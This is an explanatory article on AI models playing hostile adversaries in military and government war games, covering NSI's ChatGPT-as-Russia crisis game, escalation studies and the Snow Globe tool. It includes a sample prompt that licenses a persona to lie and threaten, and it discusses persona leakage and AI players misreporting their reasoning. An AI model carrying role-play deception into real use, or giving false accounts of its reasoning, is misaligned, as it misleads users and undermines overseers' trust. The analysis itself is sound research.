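# Hostile AI personas in military and government war games

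## War games, red teams and AI characters

A war game is an exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Armed forces and governments use war games to test plans, train officers and think through hypothetical wars. The players' own country or alliance is usually called Blue and the opponent Red, though Chinese forces swap the colours. For most of the history of war gaming, people played both sides. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now play Red. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland, planned to open a laboratory in 2026 where AI agents would play staff advisers "or even enemy leaders", according to Military Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025).

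### What war games are for

The subject of a war game is human decision-making. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes war games from military exercises, in which real units move real equipment, and from computer simulations, which mostly produce numbers (*Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD’s Wargaming Efforts*, 2023). Some games involve a few people around a table for a few hours, while a Navy logistics game that GAO observed in May 2022 had more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations.

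A war game also needs adjudication, which means deciding what happens when the two sides' moves conflict. This can be done by a panel of experts, by chance or with a table of probabilities. The game master, who runs the game, introduces new events and may check or decide the results.

Some war games are for teaching, and others are analytical games meant to answer a question. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, divide analytical games into those that explore a new problem, such as a crisis over Taiwan, and those that are run many times so that analysts can draw inferences from the whole set. What a model has to do as Red depends a good deal on the kind of game. A teaching game succeeds if the officers get better at their jobs, and a plausible and demanding opponent may be enough for that. An analytical game produces a finding about a possible war,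 which can be wrong if the model misrepresents Red.

Panda and Reddie have a more basic objection, aimed at games with no human players. They argue that a war game is valuable for what it shows about how and why people decide under pressure, whereas a game played by language models provides data on language models. A human Blue facing an AI Red still produces human data, though a commentary in Defense One (2025) doubts how useful that data is. People read other people well and often misread machines, so an AI "adversary-in-a-box" may teach more about human-machine interaction than about the military problem. That concern seems right for games that study why people make their choices, but it has less force where an officer only needs practice against an enemy who responds.

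### The Red player's job

Ian Sullivan, a civilian intelligence officer with the US Army, played in twelve war games over five years and commanded Red in nine of them. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) opens with a game in which Blue gathered its largest amphibious assault force since the invasion of Okinawa in 1945. Red struck early and at long range, aiming its missiles mainly at the ships that could land troops on an open beach. Blue's plan depended on these ships, which never reached the beaches. The transports behind them needed a working port to unload.

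To play like that, a Red commander must know the enemy's doctrine, past operations and political aims as well as its weapons. Sullivan's teams drew experts from military and civilian intelligence agencies, and they had to turn this knowledge into a campaign. They also had to understand Blue, sometimes as well as Blue understood itself.

Red's job is both to keep Blue off balance and to help Blue see afterwards why Red acted as it did. Its hostility is meant to help Blue and ends with the game. Sullivan thinks that a Red commander without tact and good humour can wreck a game, partly because Blue players are prone to protest that a move "would never happen" or that Red cheated. He cites Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US exercise meant to validate a new approach to war, as a warning. A Red side under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, exposed flaws in the approach, and the command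 responded by resetting the game and heavily constraining Red.

The term "red team" also covers people who attack a plan's assumptions without pretending to be any particular enemy. Modern Civil Service's *Skills, wargaming and red teaming: how the MOD is challenging defence thinking* (2023) reports that a British Ministry of Defence office with a core staff of around 25 ran almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years as part of this work.

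### Why good Red players are scarce

The hardest person to find for a war game is someone who thinks like the other side. Dale Rielage, a red-teaming specialist, gives several examples of players who didn't in the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Gaming Must Get Red Right* (2017). Before the Second World War, American officers who played Japan at the Naval War College used Japanese ships and weapons as they thought best, and the US Navy failed to appreciate Japan's emphasis on night fighting and the power of its torpedoes. More recent officers tended to play coastal cruise missiles as if they were long-range artillery, since almost none of them had ever used one. This habit, called mirror-imaging, also occurs outside the United States. Sullivan quotes a Chinese admiral's complaint that the two sides in his navy's games "were like twins".

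The way Red teams are assembled adds to the problem. Rielage wrote that Red in most Naval War College games was "essentially a pickup team" of intelligence specialists who had rarely worked together, and that a senior but inexperienced member occasionally used rank and force of personality to push a game to a dubious result. War gamers also disagree about who should play Red. GAO found that some guidance recommends intelligence analysts, while some also calls for operations experts, because analysts may lack experience in making realistic plans.

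Demand for war games also exceeds supply. Naval War College officials told GAO that they could meet about 40 percent of requests for games, and eight of the eleven US combatant commands said that they lacked the resources they needed. These figures cover war gaming as a whole and do not count Red players separately, but finding a good Red is part of what a short-staffed office must do for each game. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), Wolfe, who tested an AI Red with NATO officers, calls human red-teaming "resource-intensive, difficult to scale". A model is available at any hour and does not rotate to another post. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), APL built its Strategic AI Gaming Engine so that one person could play on demand, with chatbots standing in for everyone else, including adversary leaders.

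### Giving a model a persona

A persona is a character that a model is told or trained to play, with its own goals, temperament and knowledge. A hostile persona is meant to oppose, threaten, deceive or attack the human players within the exercise.

Writing the character into the model's instructions is the simplest method and, according to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), the predominant one. In a war game these instructions form the operational prompt, the written text that sets the model's role and rules for the whole game. A very short one, for an invented state called Torvia, might read:

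> You are the government of Torvia, and you intend to take control of the Orsk Strait from your neighbour Aldmark before winter. You are proud, suspicious of every foreign offer and quick to answer a public insult. Each turn, choose one set of military, diplomatic and economic actions and give the game master your reasons. Your actions may include threats, false statements and attacks on Aldmark's ships.

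The model generates a move that fits both this text and the latest events of the game, without changing internally. It uses patterns from its original training data to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, such as how proud governments tend to behave or what a navy can do in a strait.

Designers can fill some of those gaps with documents. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by Williams, Joyce and colleagues in Small Wars Journal, describes how instructors and students at the college gave a model the full scenario, joint military doctrine, "enemy battle books" and tables of missile probabilities in November 2025. All of this fit in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, which held 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the material is too long to fit, software can search a store of documents and insert the relevant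 passages at each turn. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) notes that some systems keep what a character knows separate from how the character speaks. Military analysts could then update an enemy's missile stocks without rewriting the character of its leader.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples, such as a leader's speeches and past decisions. It does not reliably improve role-play. *Character-R1* (2026) compares training methods on a benchmark that scores role-play for qualities such as memory, knowledge, emotion and believability. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.726 to 3.589, but raised the score of another, Llama-3.2-3B, from 3.681 to 3.713. A method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers rather than examples to copy, raised both scores, to 3.832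 and 3.800. The gains are small, and the benchmark tests general role-play without any war games, so the result is at most a warning against assuming that more training makes a model portray an enemy more faithfully.

Persona fidelity is the technical name for how closely a model's behaviour matches its assigned character. Researchers measure it with human judges, reward models (programs trained to score answers) or other language models. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the drawbacks of each method.

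### Three senses of "hostile"

The prompt for Torvia contains three kinds of hostility that are easy to confuse. The plan to seize the strait is a hostile goal, because Torvia can succeed only if Aldmark loses. Pride and suspicion are a hostile temperament, which affects how Torvia interprets events and how quickly it loses patience. The threats, lies and attacks on ships are hostile conduct.

A persona can have any of these without the others. Without the sentence about pride, Torvia becomes a cold planner that still wants the strait and sinks ships. The model that played Russia against Wolfe's NATO officers was roughly of this type. It obstructed and deceived, but reviewers found it measured. An adviser on Blue's staff could have only the temperament, urging force at every meeting while sharing all of Blue's goals. A program that attacks a friendly network to find its weak points engages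 in hostile conduct on behalf of the network's owner.

If an AI Red seems too gentle, its designers need to know whether it lacks a reason to fight, lacks an aggressive temperament, or declines to carry out the attack. Adding more aggressive adjectives to the prompt would address only its temperament.

### Two standards of realism

In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Kevin Mather, who leads APL's work on AI war gaming, separates two questions about a model playing Red. He calls how well the model can replicate an adversary the "much harder question", and how well it can replicate human players who are trying to replicate one "slightly easier".

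Researchers can test fairly directly whether a model plays like a human Red team by giving both the same scenario and comparing their moves. They have no such test of whether it behaves like the real foreign government, because that government will not take part and the war in question has not happened. Wolfe asked Russia specialists and the participating officers whether the model's behaviour was plausible, and acknowledges that their judgement was a substitute for real adversaries. A good rating from such a panel means that the model fits what the experts believe about Russia, so it would not reveal a mistake they all share.

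Human Red players are also a questionable standard for an AI to match. According to the official history, quoted by Rielage, students playing Red in the Naval War College's Global War Games of 1979 to 1983 "tended to 'worst-case'", concentrating on Blue's known weaknesses and ignoring Red's own limits. An AI that copied them would repeat the mistake. Skilled players also differ from the real enemy. Pentagon observers once asked Sullivan, "How much better are you than Red would be in a real fight?" He answered that his team was probably better, because it understood Blue as well as it understood Red. An AI copy of Sullivan would be excellent to practice against but a poor basis for estimating losses.

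Rielage would keep both kinds of Red. Operations experts who ignore the enemy's doctrine show the most damage the enemy's weapons could do, while specialists who imitate the enemy's thinking show what Blue will probably face. Either approach is acceptable as long as the people reading the results know which one was used.

### How a hostile persona can fail

A hostile persona may be too mild. The model may refuse to threaten or deceive, or it may steer each crisis towards talks. At the staff college, officers had to increase the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of enemy missile salvoes. Earlier versions, built without the probability tables and fixed templates, had suffered from "unacceptable Blue bias". Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that the same model generated Red's reactions, which students checked,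 and adjudicated the results. The case therefore does not show whether the model played Red too cautiously or judged the results too much in Blue's favour. Either way, an uncorrected game would have made Blue's plan look safer than it was.

A persona can also be aggressive in ways that no enemy Blue will face would be. The classic human version of this error is mirror-imaging, in which players assume the enemy thinks as they do. Panda and Reddie suggest that language models lean towards escalation because the available writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats, deterrence and shows of resolve than about winding down a crisis, though they do not test this explanation. James Miller of APL has admitted that the laboratory's gaming engine "loves to go off the rails" when chatbots fill every seat and no human checks them. He argues that even the wild outcomes give people something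 to think about. That may be true for brainstorming, but wild outcomes are errors in a game meant to show what a particular government would do.

The remaining failure is persona leakage, in which an AI shows behaviour it adopted for a role when it has not been assigned that role. The enemy's hostility then appears outside the exercise, and this can happen even when the enemy is perfectly convincing. Leakage could happen in three ways.

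One way a hostile persona can leak outside the game is through training. Fine-tuning alters the weights that produce all of a model's answers, so a model trained to deceive as Torvia might also deceive a clerk who uses it for unrelated work. Laboratory work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is a reason to take this risk seriously. If the persona has leaked through training, the behaviour appears in new conversations that don't mention the game.

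Leakage through conversation or memory requires no training. Suppose an officer finishes the game and, in the same session, asks the model for an honest assessment of Blue's plan. The context window still contains the instruction to make false statements and several turns in which the model made them, so the answer may follow that pattern. Some systems also save notes from one session and insert them into later ones, which could carry the role into those sessions. Starting a new conversation with an empty memory should end the leakage.

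The last route is through actions on real systems. Some models can run commands, send messages or search networks, and a model playing an attacker may reach a machine owned by someone outside the exercise. This can happen even when the model follows its instructions exactly, if its connections extend beyond the practice network its role was meant to cover. Clearing the conversation does not undo a break-in to a company's server, so protection against this route depends on what the model can connect to and which permissions it has before the game begins.

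## An AI Russia against NATO defence attachés

In November 2025 the National Security Institute (NSI), part of George Mason University's law school in Virginia, ran a crisis game in which ChatGPT played Russia. Its opponents were defence attachés, the officers whom armed forces post to embassies. Wolfe, who heads the institute's war-gaming programme, published an account of the game in June 2026 and openly acknowledged gaps in the model's instructions. Readers can therefore examine why the AI Russia behaved as it did, as well as whether it played well.

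NSI wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf model, with modest preparation, could pursue a coherent Russian strategy over several turns. The model also had to combine military force with diplomacy, trade and propaganda in ways that specialists would recognise as Russian. NSI was not training the attachés or grading NATO's decisions.

### The platform near Svalbard

The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, with an escort from Russia's Northern Fleet. It was inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, the waters in which Norway alone controls resources such as oil and fish. NATO had to decide whether the platform was a civilian installation, a business venture or a military encroachment. NSI deliberately gave both sides incomplete information.

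Blue consisted of fifteen attachés and senior military representatives from the United States, Canada and ten European allies, including Norway. In each turn, the countries first submitted their own priorities, then had thirty minutes to reach a majority consensus on a joint response. If they failed, NATO took no joint action that turn, although countries could still act alone. Red could therefore prevent a joint response by keeping the allies arguing until time ran out.

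The model received the same scenario as the attachés. Both sides moved at once in an opening stage, then played four turns, and Russia had the last move. Game masters added new developments and intelligence during the game. For each move, the model had to return a single national decision, which could contain several actions. A game master checked its moves only for obvious errors and factual impossibilities and did not rewrite them, so the behaviour the attachés faced came from the model and its prompt.

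Wolfe gives two accounts of how much time the game covered. In the body of the report, the five turns together represent roughly 24 hours. In the appendix, each turn represents roughly 24 hours, which would make the crisis five days long. This affects how realistic the game seems, because an export ban, a protest at the United Nations and a media campaign would be frantic for one day but fairly ordinary for a working week.

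It is also unclear which model NSI used. The report calls it "ChatGPT 4.0", but GPT-4 left ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum. GPT-4o replaced it and stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) announced. NSI therefore probably used GPT-4o, though software developers could still use GPT-4 through the API. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by then, so both models were old.

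### How the model was told to decide

NSI's operational prompt described Russia as a group of institutions weighted by influence. Putin's regime had the largest weight. The prompt also gave weights to the defence and foreign ministries, the FSB (Russia's domestic security service) and the SVR (its foreign intelligence service). Before each move, the model had to consider Russia's strategic priorities, each institution's influence and the risk of escalation.

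In the prompt, that last consideration was an escalation penalty, the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The weights could change during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if the diplomatic backlash against Russia grew.

Wolfe does not publish the weights or any scores, so this example is invented. Three institutions score each option from 0 to 10, and an option's net score is the weighted sum of their scores minus the penalty. The three risks average 1.67 for deniable pressure, such as interference with undersea cables (2, 1 and 2), and 7.67 for an open strike on a Norwegian ship (9, 8 and 6).

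| Option (invented figures) | Leadership, weight 0.5 | Defence ministry, weight 0.3 | Foreign ministry, weight 0.2 | Weighted sum | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deniable pressure | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.9 | 1.67 | 4.23 |
| Open strike | 6 | 9 | 2 | 6.1 | 7.67 | -1.57 |

The institutions slightly prefer the strike, by 6.1 to 5.9. The penalty reverses the order and leaves deniable pressure far ahead.

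Suppose that NATO fires on a Russian vessel and the defence ministry's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Deniable pressure now scores 4.73 and the strike scores -0.67, so the choice stays the same. The gap has shrunk from 5.80 to 5.40. At that rate, the strike would need fifteen such increases in total to win, but the game has only five moves. If the designers rescaled the weights after each change so that they still added up to 1, raising the defence ministry's weight could never make the strike win. Even if that ministry had all the weight, deniable pressure would score 3.33 and the strike 1.33.

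NSI's real numbers may have been quite different. A language model may also follow such rules only loosely, because it generates text that fits the prompt rather than running the formula as a program would. But the example matches Wolfe's account of the game, in which the increases of 0.1 made no meaningful difference to Russia's behaviour from turn to turn.

### Pressure without open war

The AI Russia kept up the pressure throughout without starting a war. It moved forces, cut selected energy exports, invented legal justifications and ran media campaigns. It also sent underwater drones to map weak points in undersea cables and placed devices near the platform to entangle approaching vessels, describing both actions as untraceable to Moscow. It gave innocent reasons for its visible military moves, such as maritime safety or protecting civilian researchers.

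The fullest example came when Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, and the model replied with five actions at once. Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested formally to the UN Security Council, and immediately banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also used staged footage to present the boarding as Norwegian aggression, and deniable underwater operations to try to deter another attempt.

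This package split the attachés between those who wanted to continue acting assertively and those who urged restraint because they feared losing the argument in public. They had earlier disagreed over how to answer a legal framework that the model had made up to justify Russia's presence. The framework had no real basis in law, but it seemed plausible enough to complicate NATO's public messaging. Some participants added that the speed of the model's replies kept them under constant pressure to reassess the risks.

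These splits are the report's best evidence that the AI Red was useful, because they show what the attachés did during play. Most of the other findings are opinions people gave afterwards. Wolfe concludes that the model was good at forcing the kind of hard choices a human Red would produce. That comparison is harder to accept, because no human Red played the scenario. Twelve countries with thirty minutes to agree might have split over almost any serious Russian move.

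Two other recent games give a rough idea of how other Red teams play Russia. Small Wars Journal's *One Game Can’t Answer the Arctic Question* (2026) describes a NATO research project's crisis game about Svalbard and Estonia, held in June 2026. The Russian side almost immediately tried to fracture the alliance while staying below the threshold of Article 5, NATO's commitment to mutual defence. NSI's model used a similar strategy, which suggests that its general approach was reasonable for this kind of scenario.

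In the other game, held in December 2025, the military analyst Franz-Stefan Gady commanded the Russian forces and chose a limited conventional attack. MTV Uutiset's *Putin murskasi Naton sotapelissä* reports that he thought the organisers had expected something more like hybrid warfare. Antena 3's *Am fost șeful armatei ruse. Am atacat NATO și am câștigat* reports that his side also relied on the threat of nuclear weapons, whereas the AI Russia never made a nuclear threat. The games had different scenarios and aims, so the contrast does not show which Red was more like Moscow, but the attachés did not have to face Gady's kind of play.

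### Mistakes that look like lies

The model got some basic facts wrong. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited the 1974 SOLAS Convention, a treaty on the safety of life at sea, as the legal basis. The Latvian attaché pointed out during the game that SOLAS does not provide for such zones. In Turn 1 the model also ordered preferential terms for liquefied natural gas exports to Poland, which does not buy any from Russia. Both moves got past the game master's light review.

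The SOLAS citation could have been a Russian lie or a mistake by ChatGPT, an ambiguity peculiar to hostile personas. A government that invents legal pretexts might well misquote a treaty on purpose, and Wolfe counts the model's fabricated legal framework among its successes. The attachés would have seen the same text in either case. Only a private note to the game master, stating that the claim was false and why Russia was making it, could have shown which it was, and the prompt did not ask for one. The Polish gas offer is easier to classify as a mistake, because Russia had nothing obvious to gain from a false claim that Poland could check at once.

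NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway found a similar mixture of fluency and error in its first AI-enabled war game, held on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures" when AI played the whole game without people. In a later phase, with people playing alongside the AI, the centre supplied the rules in a structured format, and compliance improved significantly.

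That result supports one of Wolfe's simpler proposals, to add a fact-checking step, either by the game master or within the prompt. A short table of who sells what to whom would have been enough to catch the Polish error. Asking the model to check its own work is less reassuring, since it may repeat the false information that produced the mistake.

### A Russia that was too rational

Four Russia specialists who had not taken part reviewed the model's play, and the attachés gave their own assessments. Both groups recognised the ambiguity, the deniable operations and the mixing of legal, economic and military pressure as typical of Russia. Their main complaint was that the AI Russia was too logical. It moved in orderly steps, managed escalation carefully and stayed consistent from turn to turn.

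The specialists described the real Russian leadership as more volatile than the model. They said it makes symbolic threats, takes risks that reflect the leader's own character and sometimes answers a slight with highly disproportionate force. One reviewer compared its approach to escalation to a repeated game of chicken. The model did none of this. It made no aggressive overflights and no personal threats through private channels between heads of state. It also did not show the deep suspicion that, in the specialists' view, leads Moscow to see hostility even in well-meant Western actions.

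The model's Russia also worked too smoothly. Every package of actions was complete and well coordinated, whereas real Russian operations suffer from supply problems, corruption, poor communication and subordinates who distort what they report upwards. NSI had assumed that the model would add these difficulties from its general knowledge, but it did not. The prompt also left out the GRU, the military intelligence service that has historically driven many of Russia's most aggressive deniable operations.

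Participants also felt that Russia kept up its pressure whatever NATO did, as if the outcome were predetermined. The invented example shows how this can be true even if Russia was also too cautious. If one option scores far above the others and events barely change the scores, Russia applies the same moderate pressure every turn, whether NATO is firm or conciliatory.

### Where the caution came from

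Wolfe blames both the prompt and the model. The prompt's escalation penalty rewarded caution, and nothing in the prompt represented anger, pride or brinkmanship. The model was trained on a very broad range of text and may default to reasoned, consensus-style answers.

There is a strong case that the prompt caused some of the restraint that reviewers found un-Russian. If the penalty worked as NSI intended, it favoured deniable pressure over open force in every turn. Wolfe also credits the weighting with encouraging the pressure below the level of open war that reviewers praised. The resemblance to Russian practice is therefore partly the designers' work, which makes it weaker evidence of what ChatGPT knows about Russia.

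A separate experiment shows that a few words can strongly affect such play. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had the small model Mistral-7B play eight countries over fourteen simulated days, with ten runs for each version of the instructions. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. When the addition told the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. NSI's penalty was likewise a standing reminder of what could go wrong. Mistral-7B is much weaker than the model NSI used, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

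Evidence from an earlier NSI game, run in December 2023, also points to the model itself. In that game GPT-4 had only the scenario and basic instructions, without any penalty. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how GPT-4 and a group of people separately played the same committee of senior American officials in a crisis over Taiwan. The people threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the Taiwan Strait. GPT-4 sought high-level talks and legal remedies. The human team playing China backed down against the people but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when it faced GPT-4.

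So GPT-4 could be cautious without a penalty, at least when it played the United States. But the game had no proper control, and Jaffer and Jones could not say whether the caution came from the prompt, the training data or something else. The human players suspected the safety guardrails that developers build into their models. Researchers have since studied that possibility by asking models to play villains.

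*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests a more specific cause. In its three English-language geopolitical scenarios, models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions. In a civilian scenario about a championship, they chose the equivalent high-risk option 85.6 percent of the time when the choice was framed in terms of losses. The paper attributes this difference to the language of statecraft, which it argues makes the models less willing to take risks. If that is right, a prompt full of ministries, sea zones and UN procedure would encourage caution through its vocabulary alone, and ChatGPT may not be cautious in general.

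Language models have not always shown restraint in other war games. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) cites a study by Kenneth Payne in which models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. In the article's own experiment, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They found ways out of the crisis in two versions of the game, but used nuclear weapons in a third, where one state, Red, had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. The experimenters ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have isolated the cause.

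NSI's AI Russia had priorities but no defined end goal. The lack of a goal, combined with the penalty, seems to me the most likely explanation for its behaviour, with the model's own tendencies making it worse. NSI could easily test this by replaying the scenario many times, first without the penalty, then with a clear objective, and then with a different model.

### Giving the model a leader

Wolfe's main proposal is a leadership profile of Putin. The prompt stated that Putin's regime mattered most but did not describe how he takes decisions. A profile would set out his tolerance for risk, his personal triggers, how he prefers to send signals and the point at which he would respond disproportionately. The model would work out what the institutions favour, then filter the result through the profile before choosing a move.

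In the invented example, the leadership holds half of the influence but scores both options at 6, so giving it more weight would not favour the strike. A profile has to change the scores. Suppose that Norway humiliates the Russian leader by broadcasting the boarding live, raising his score for the strike to 10 and lowering his score for deniable pressure to 3. Deniable pressure still wins, by 2.73 to 0.43, because the penalty is unchanged. If the humiliation also halves the penalty, the strike wins by 4.27 to 3.57.

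A profile added to the old prompt could therefore produce a Russia that sounds angrier but makes the same moves. Wolfe seems to recognise this and proposes letting a profile override the model's default caution. The report also calls for certain conditions to trigger much larger shifts, such as a jump in risk tolerance after a perceived humiliation or a sharp retreat after NATO credibly commits forces.

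It is harder to tell whether the profile is right. Whoever sets the humiliation trigger largely decides when Russia will lash out, so Blue may learn the designer's theory of Putin. If the same specialists write the profile and judge the game, their approval will be weak evidence that the profile is accurate. A better check would be to write the profile from some past crises and see whether the model's choices match Russia's in others, although the model's training data may already include how those ended.

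Making the model more random would be a poor way to create a more erratic Russia. Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they pick less likely words. Elbaum and Panter found that escalation scores ranged from about 1 to 12 at a high temperature and from about 1 to 5 at a very low one. Raising the temperature could make Russia more erratic, but its outbursts would have no connection to anything NATO did. Officers would learn nothing from random attacks about which actions to avoid, such as humiliating an opponent.

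### Goals, explanations and friction

The report also recommends giving the model a clear strategic objective that the game master can see from the start. At one point the model proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian purpose. With a stated objective, the game master could ask what such a move was for. The nuclear game in War on the Rocks suggests that an objective can strongly affect how a model plays, but can also push it too far. "Settle the dispute on Russia's terms" sets no limit on the means, whereas "Keep the platform in place until spring without giving NATO grounds to invoke Article 5" would also give the model a reason for restraint.

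Another proposal is a decision audit, in which the model would list the alternatives it considered, explain why it rejected them and show how its choice served the objective. NSI's prompt asked for two or three sentences of rationale and a one-line summary of each institution's view, and the answers mostly described what a move would achieve.

This would help a game master spot empty moves, but the audit might not reveal the real reasons for a choice. War on the Rocks lists misreported reasoning among the known faults of AI players. The audit could also make the model even more cautious. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, an instruction to think through a strategy before acting lowered escalation by 28 percent. That instruction also told the model to reduce the chance of unwanted reactions from adversaries, so the thinking alone may not have caused the drop. NSI's audit would be better without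 such wording.

The game master needs to read the audit during play, but Blue should see it only afterwards, when a human Red commander would explain what the Red team had been doing. Participants complained that they could not interpret Russia's intentions, which Wolfe treats as a loss of realism, but governments in a real crisis do not receive their opponent's reasoning either.

To add the missing friction, Wolfe suggests giving the model named leaders with biographies, real organisational rivalries and limited resources. Some of this friction may belong in adjudication instead. A Russian president can order a perfectly coordinated operation and then find that half of it failed. A game master could reproduce this by delaying some orders, making others fail, and giving the model falsely optimistic reports from its own side.

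### Would a newer model do better?

An obvious objection to the NSI game is that its model was out of date. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues tested six more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). They used four simulations that students at American universities had already played, including one about the Arctic that involved Russia. The models received the same country briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of actions.

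The newer models still explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. Their agreement with the students was lowest in the Arctic game. Despite their cooperative language, every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Solopova and colleagues pooled countries and scenarios for these results, so they do not show how any model played Russia. They do give reason to doubt that a newer model and a set of country briefings would be enough to produce the volatile Russia that NSI's reviewers had in mind.

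### What one game can support

NSI played its scenario once. The same prompt can produce different games, as the spread of scores in Elbaum and Panter's runs shows, so nobody knows whether the attachés faced a typical version of this Russia.

This weakens the finding of excessive rationality more than it might seem, because even a volatile government does not commit the sudden, disproportionate acts the experts expected in every crisis. If Russia lashed out in one crisis in five (an invented figure), a faithful model would look measured in four games out of five. The finding is more convincing where it concerns behaviour the experts consider routine, such as aggressive flights and theatrical displays of force, and where the prompt explains the omission.

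The reviewers also judged only plausibility, so their verdicts do not show that the model matched Moscow or a human Red team. Wolfe reports that the reviewers agreed on some points and raised widely different concerns on others, but gives no ratings to show how far they agreed. The report describes no blind comparison in which reviewers judged moves without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them.

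A human Red team would have allowed such a comparison. NSI could ask Russia specialists to play under the same conditions, then mix their moves with the model's and ask other specialists to rate them all. If the human team also avoided nuclear threats over a drilling platform, the model's restraint would look much less like a fault.

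## CIA experiments with simulated leaders and aggressive advisers

Wolfe's idea of giving an AI Russia a profile of its leader had a precedent. Researchers at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture capital fund that the CIA helped to found, had already written personas for historical foreign leaders and tried them in geopolitical games. They used Snow Globe, their own open-source program, in which language models can play every part in a text-based war game, including the referee. In-Q-Tel and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation then used the program to test AI advisers on human players, including one adviser that always preferred the most aggressive option.

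### One turn of an open-ended game

Most earlier programs for automating war games let players choose only from a fixed set of moves and took a long time to build. Hogan and Brennen (2024) recount in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* that the designers of a RAND system in the 1980s expected to spend most of 1984 writing fewer than half a dozen models of how players escalate. In Snow Globe, players can propose anything that would be possible in real life, and a persona can be one sentence long.

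A game begins with a scenario. In Hogan and Brennen's main example, two invented countries in Central Asia, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both have nuclear weapons. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan, declares independence. Most of its residents belong to Crimsonia's main ethnic group, and the province's leaders ask Crimsonia to defend them. The program keeps a running history of the game and can give each player a different, incomplete version if the designers want to keep some facts secret.

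Each leader then gets a persona. The "dove" premier of Crimsonia aims to avoid war "at all costs" and to unite the Crimsonian people if possible. The "hawk" premier aims to unite them "even if it requires starting a war".

To produce a move, the program sends the model the history, the persona and a question: "What action or actions do you take in response?" Neither leader sees the other's plan. In the published sample turn, both leaders are doves. Azuristan's president offers Tyriana investment and tax breaks, sends more troops to the border, and would consider a peaceful division of the country as a last resort. Crimsonia's premier supports Tyriana's independence but proposes international mediation.

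A separate agent, the "control", is the game master. It receives both leaders' plans and adjudicates without dice or combat tables, following an instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". In the sample turn, it mostly restates what the two leaders said they would do.

The control also introduces new events, following the instruction "Include unexpected consequences." In the sample, several of Tyriana's leaders defect to Azuristan, and ethnic tensions flare up elsewhere in both countries. The control's narrative becomes part of the history, and the leaders respond to it in the next turn.

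A person can take over any of these roles by reading the prompt that the model would have received and typing a reply into a web page. A human can therefore face an AI enemy, as the attachés did in NSI's game, or lead a team of AI assistants with different personas.

### From hawks to historical leaders

Hogan and Brennen tested whether the personas made any difference by running the Tyriana crisis 20 times with each of three pairings. Each run had one move, covering a year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of the 20 runs with two doves, 4 with a dove in Azuristan and a hawk in Crimsonia, and 14 with two hawks.

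The jump to 14 is too large to dismiss as luck. The difference between 1 and 4 is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the raw probabilities seriously. The hawks' descriptions mention starting a war, so the result shows that the model acts on explicit permission to fight, not that it could work out from a biography when a particular leader would fight. Because the control wrote the outcomes, the counts reflect its storytelling as well as the leaders' plans.

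Later work with historical leaders came closer to that harder task. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes personas of these leaders built from public information on sites such as Wikipedia. Each persona included the leader's political leanings, leadership style and preferred way of making decisions. Brennan and colleagues found in multiple experiments that personas could significantly change the course of a game, but they do not name the leaders or give any counts.

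A change in how the game unfolds is weak evidence that a leader's description is accurate, because a badly mistaken description would change the game too. The model had probably seen much of the same public material in training, in which case the description mainly identifies which leader to imitate and adds little new information.

### Six advisers for six players

The first game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA team designed together took place in April 2025. Six people worked with one another and with AI assistants on a strategic response to a geopolitical crisis among countries with fictional names. The organisers wanted to learn how intelligence officers might work with conversational AI.

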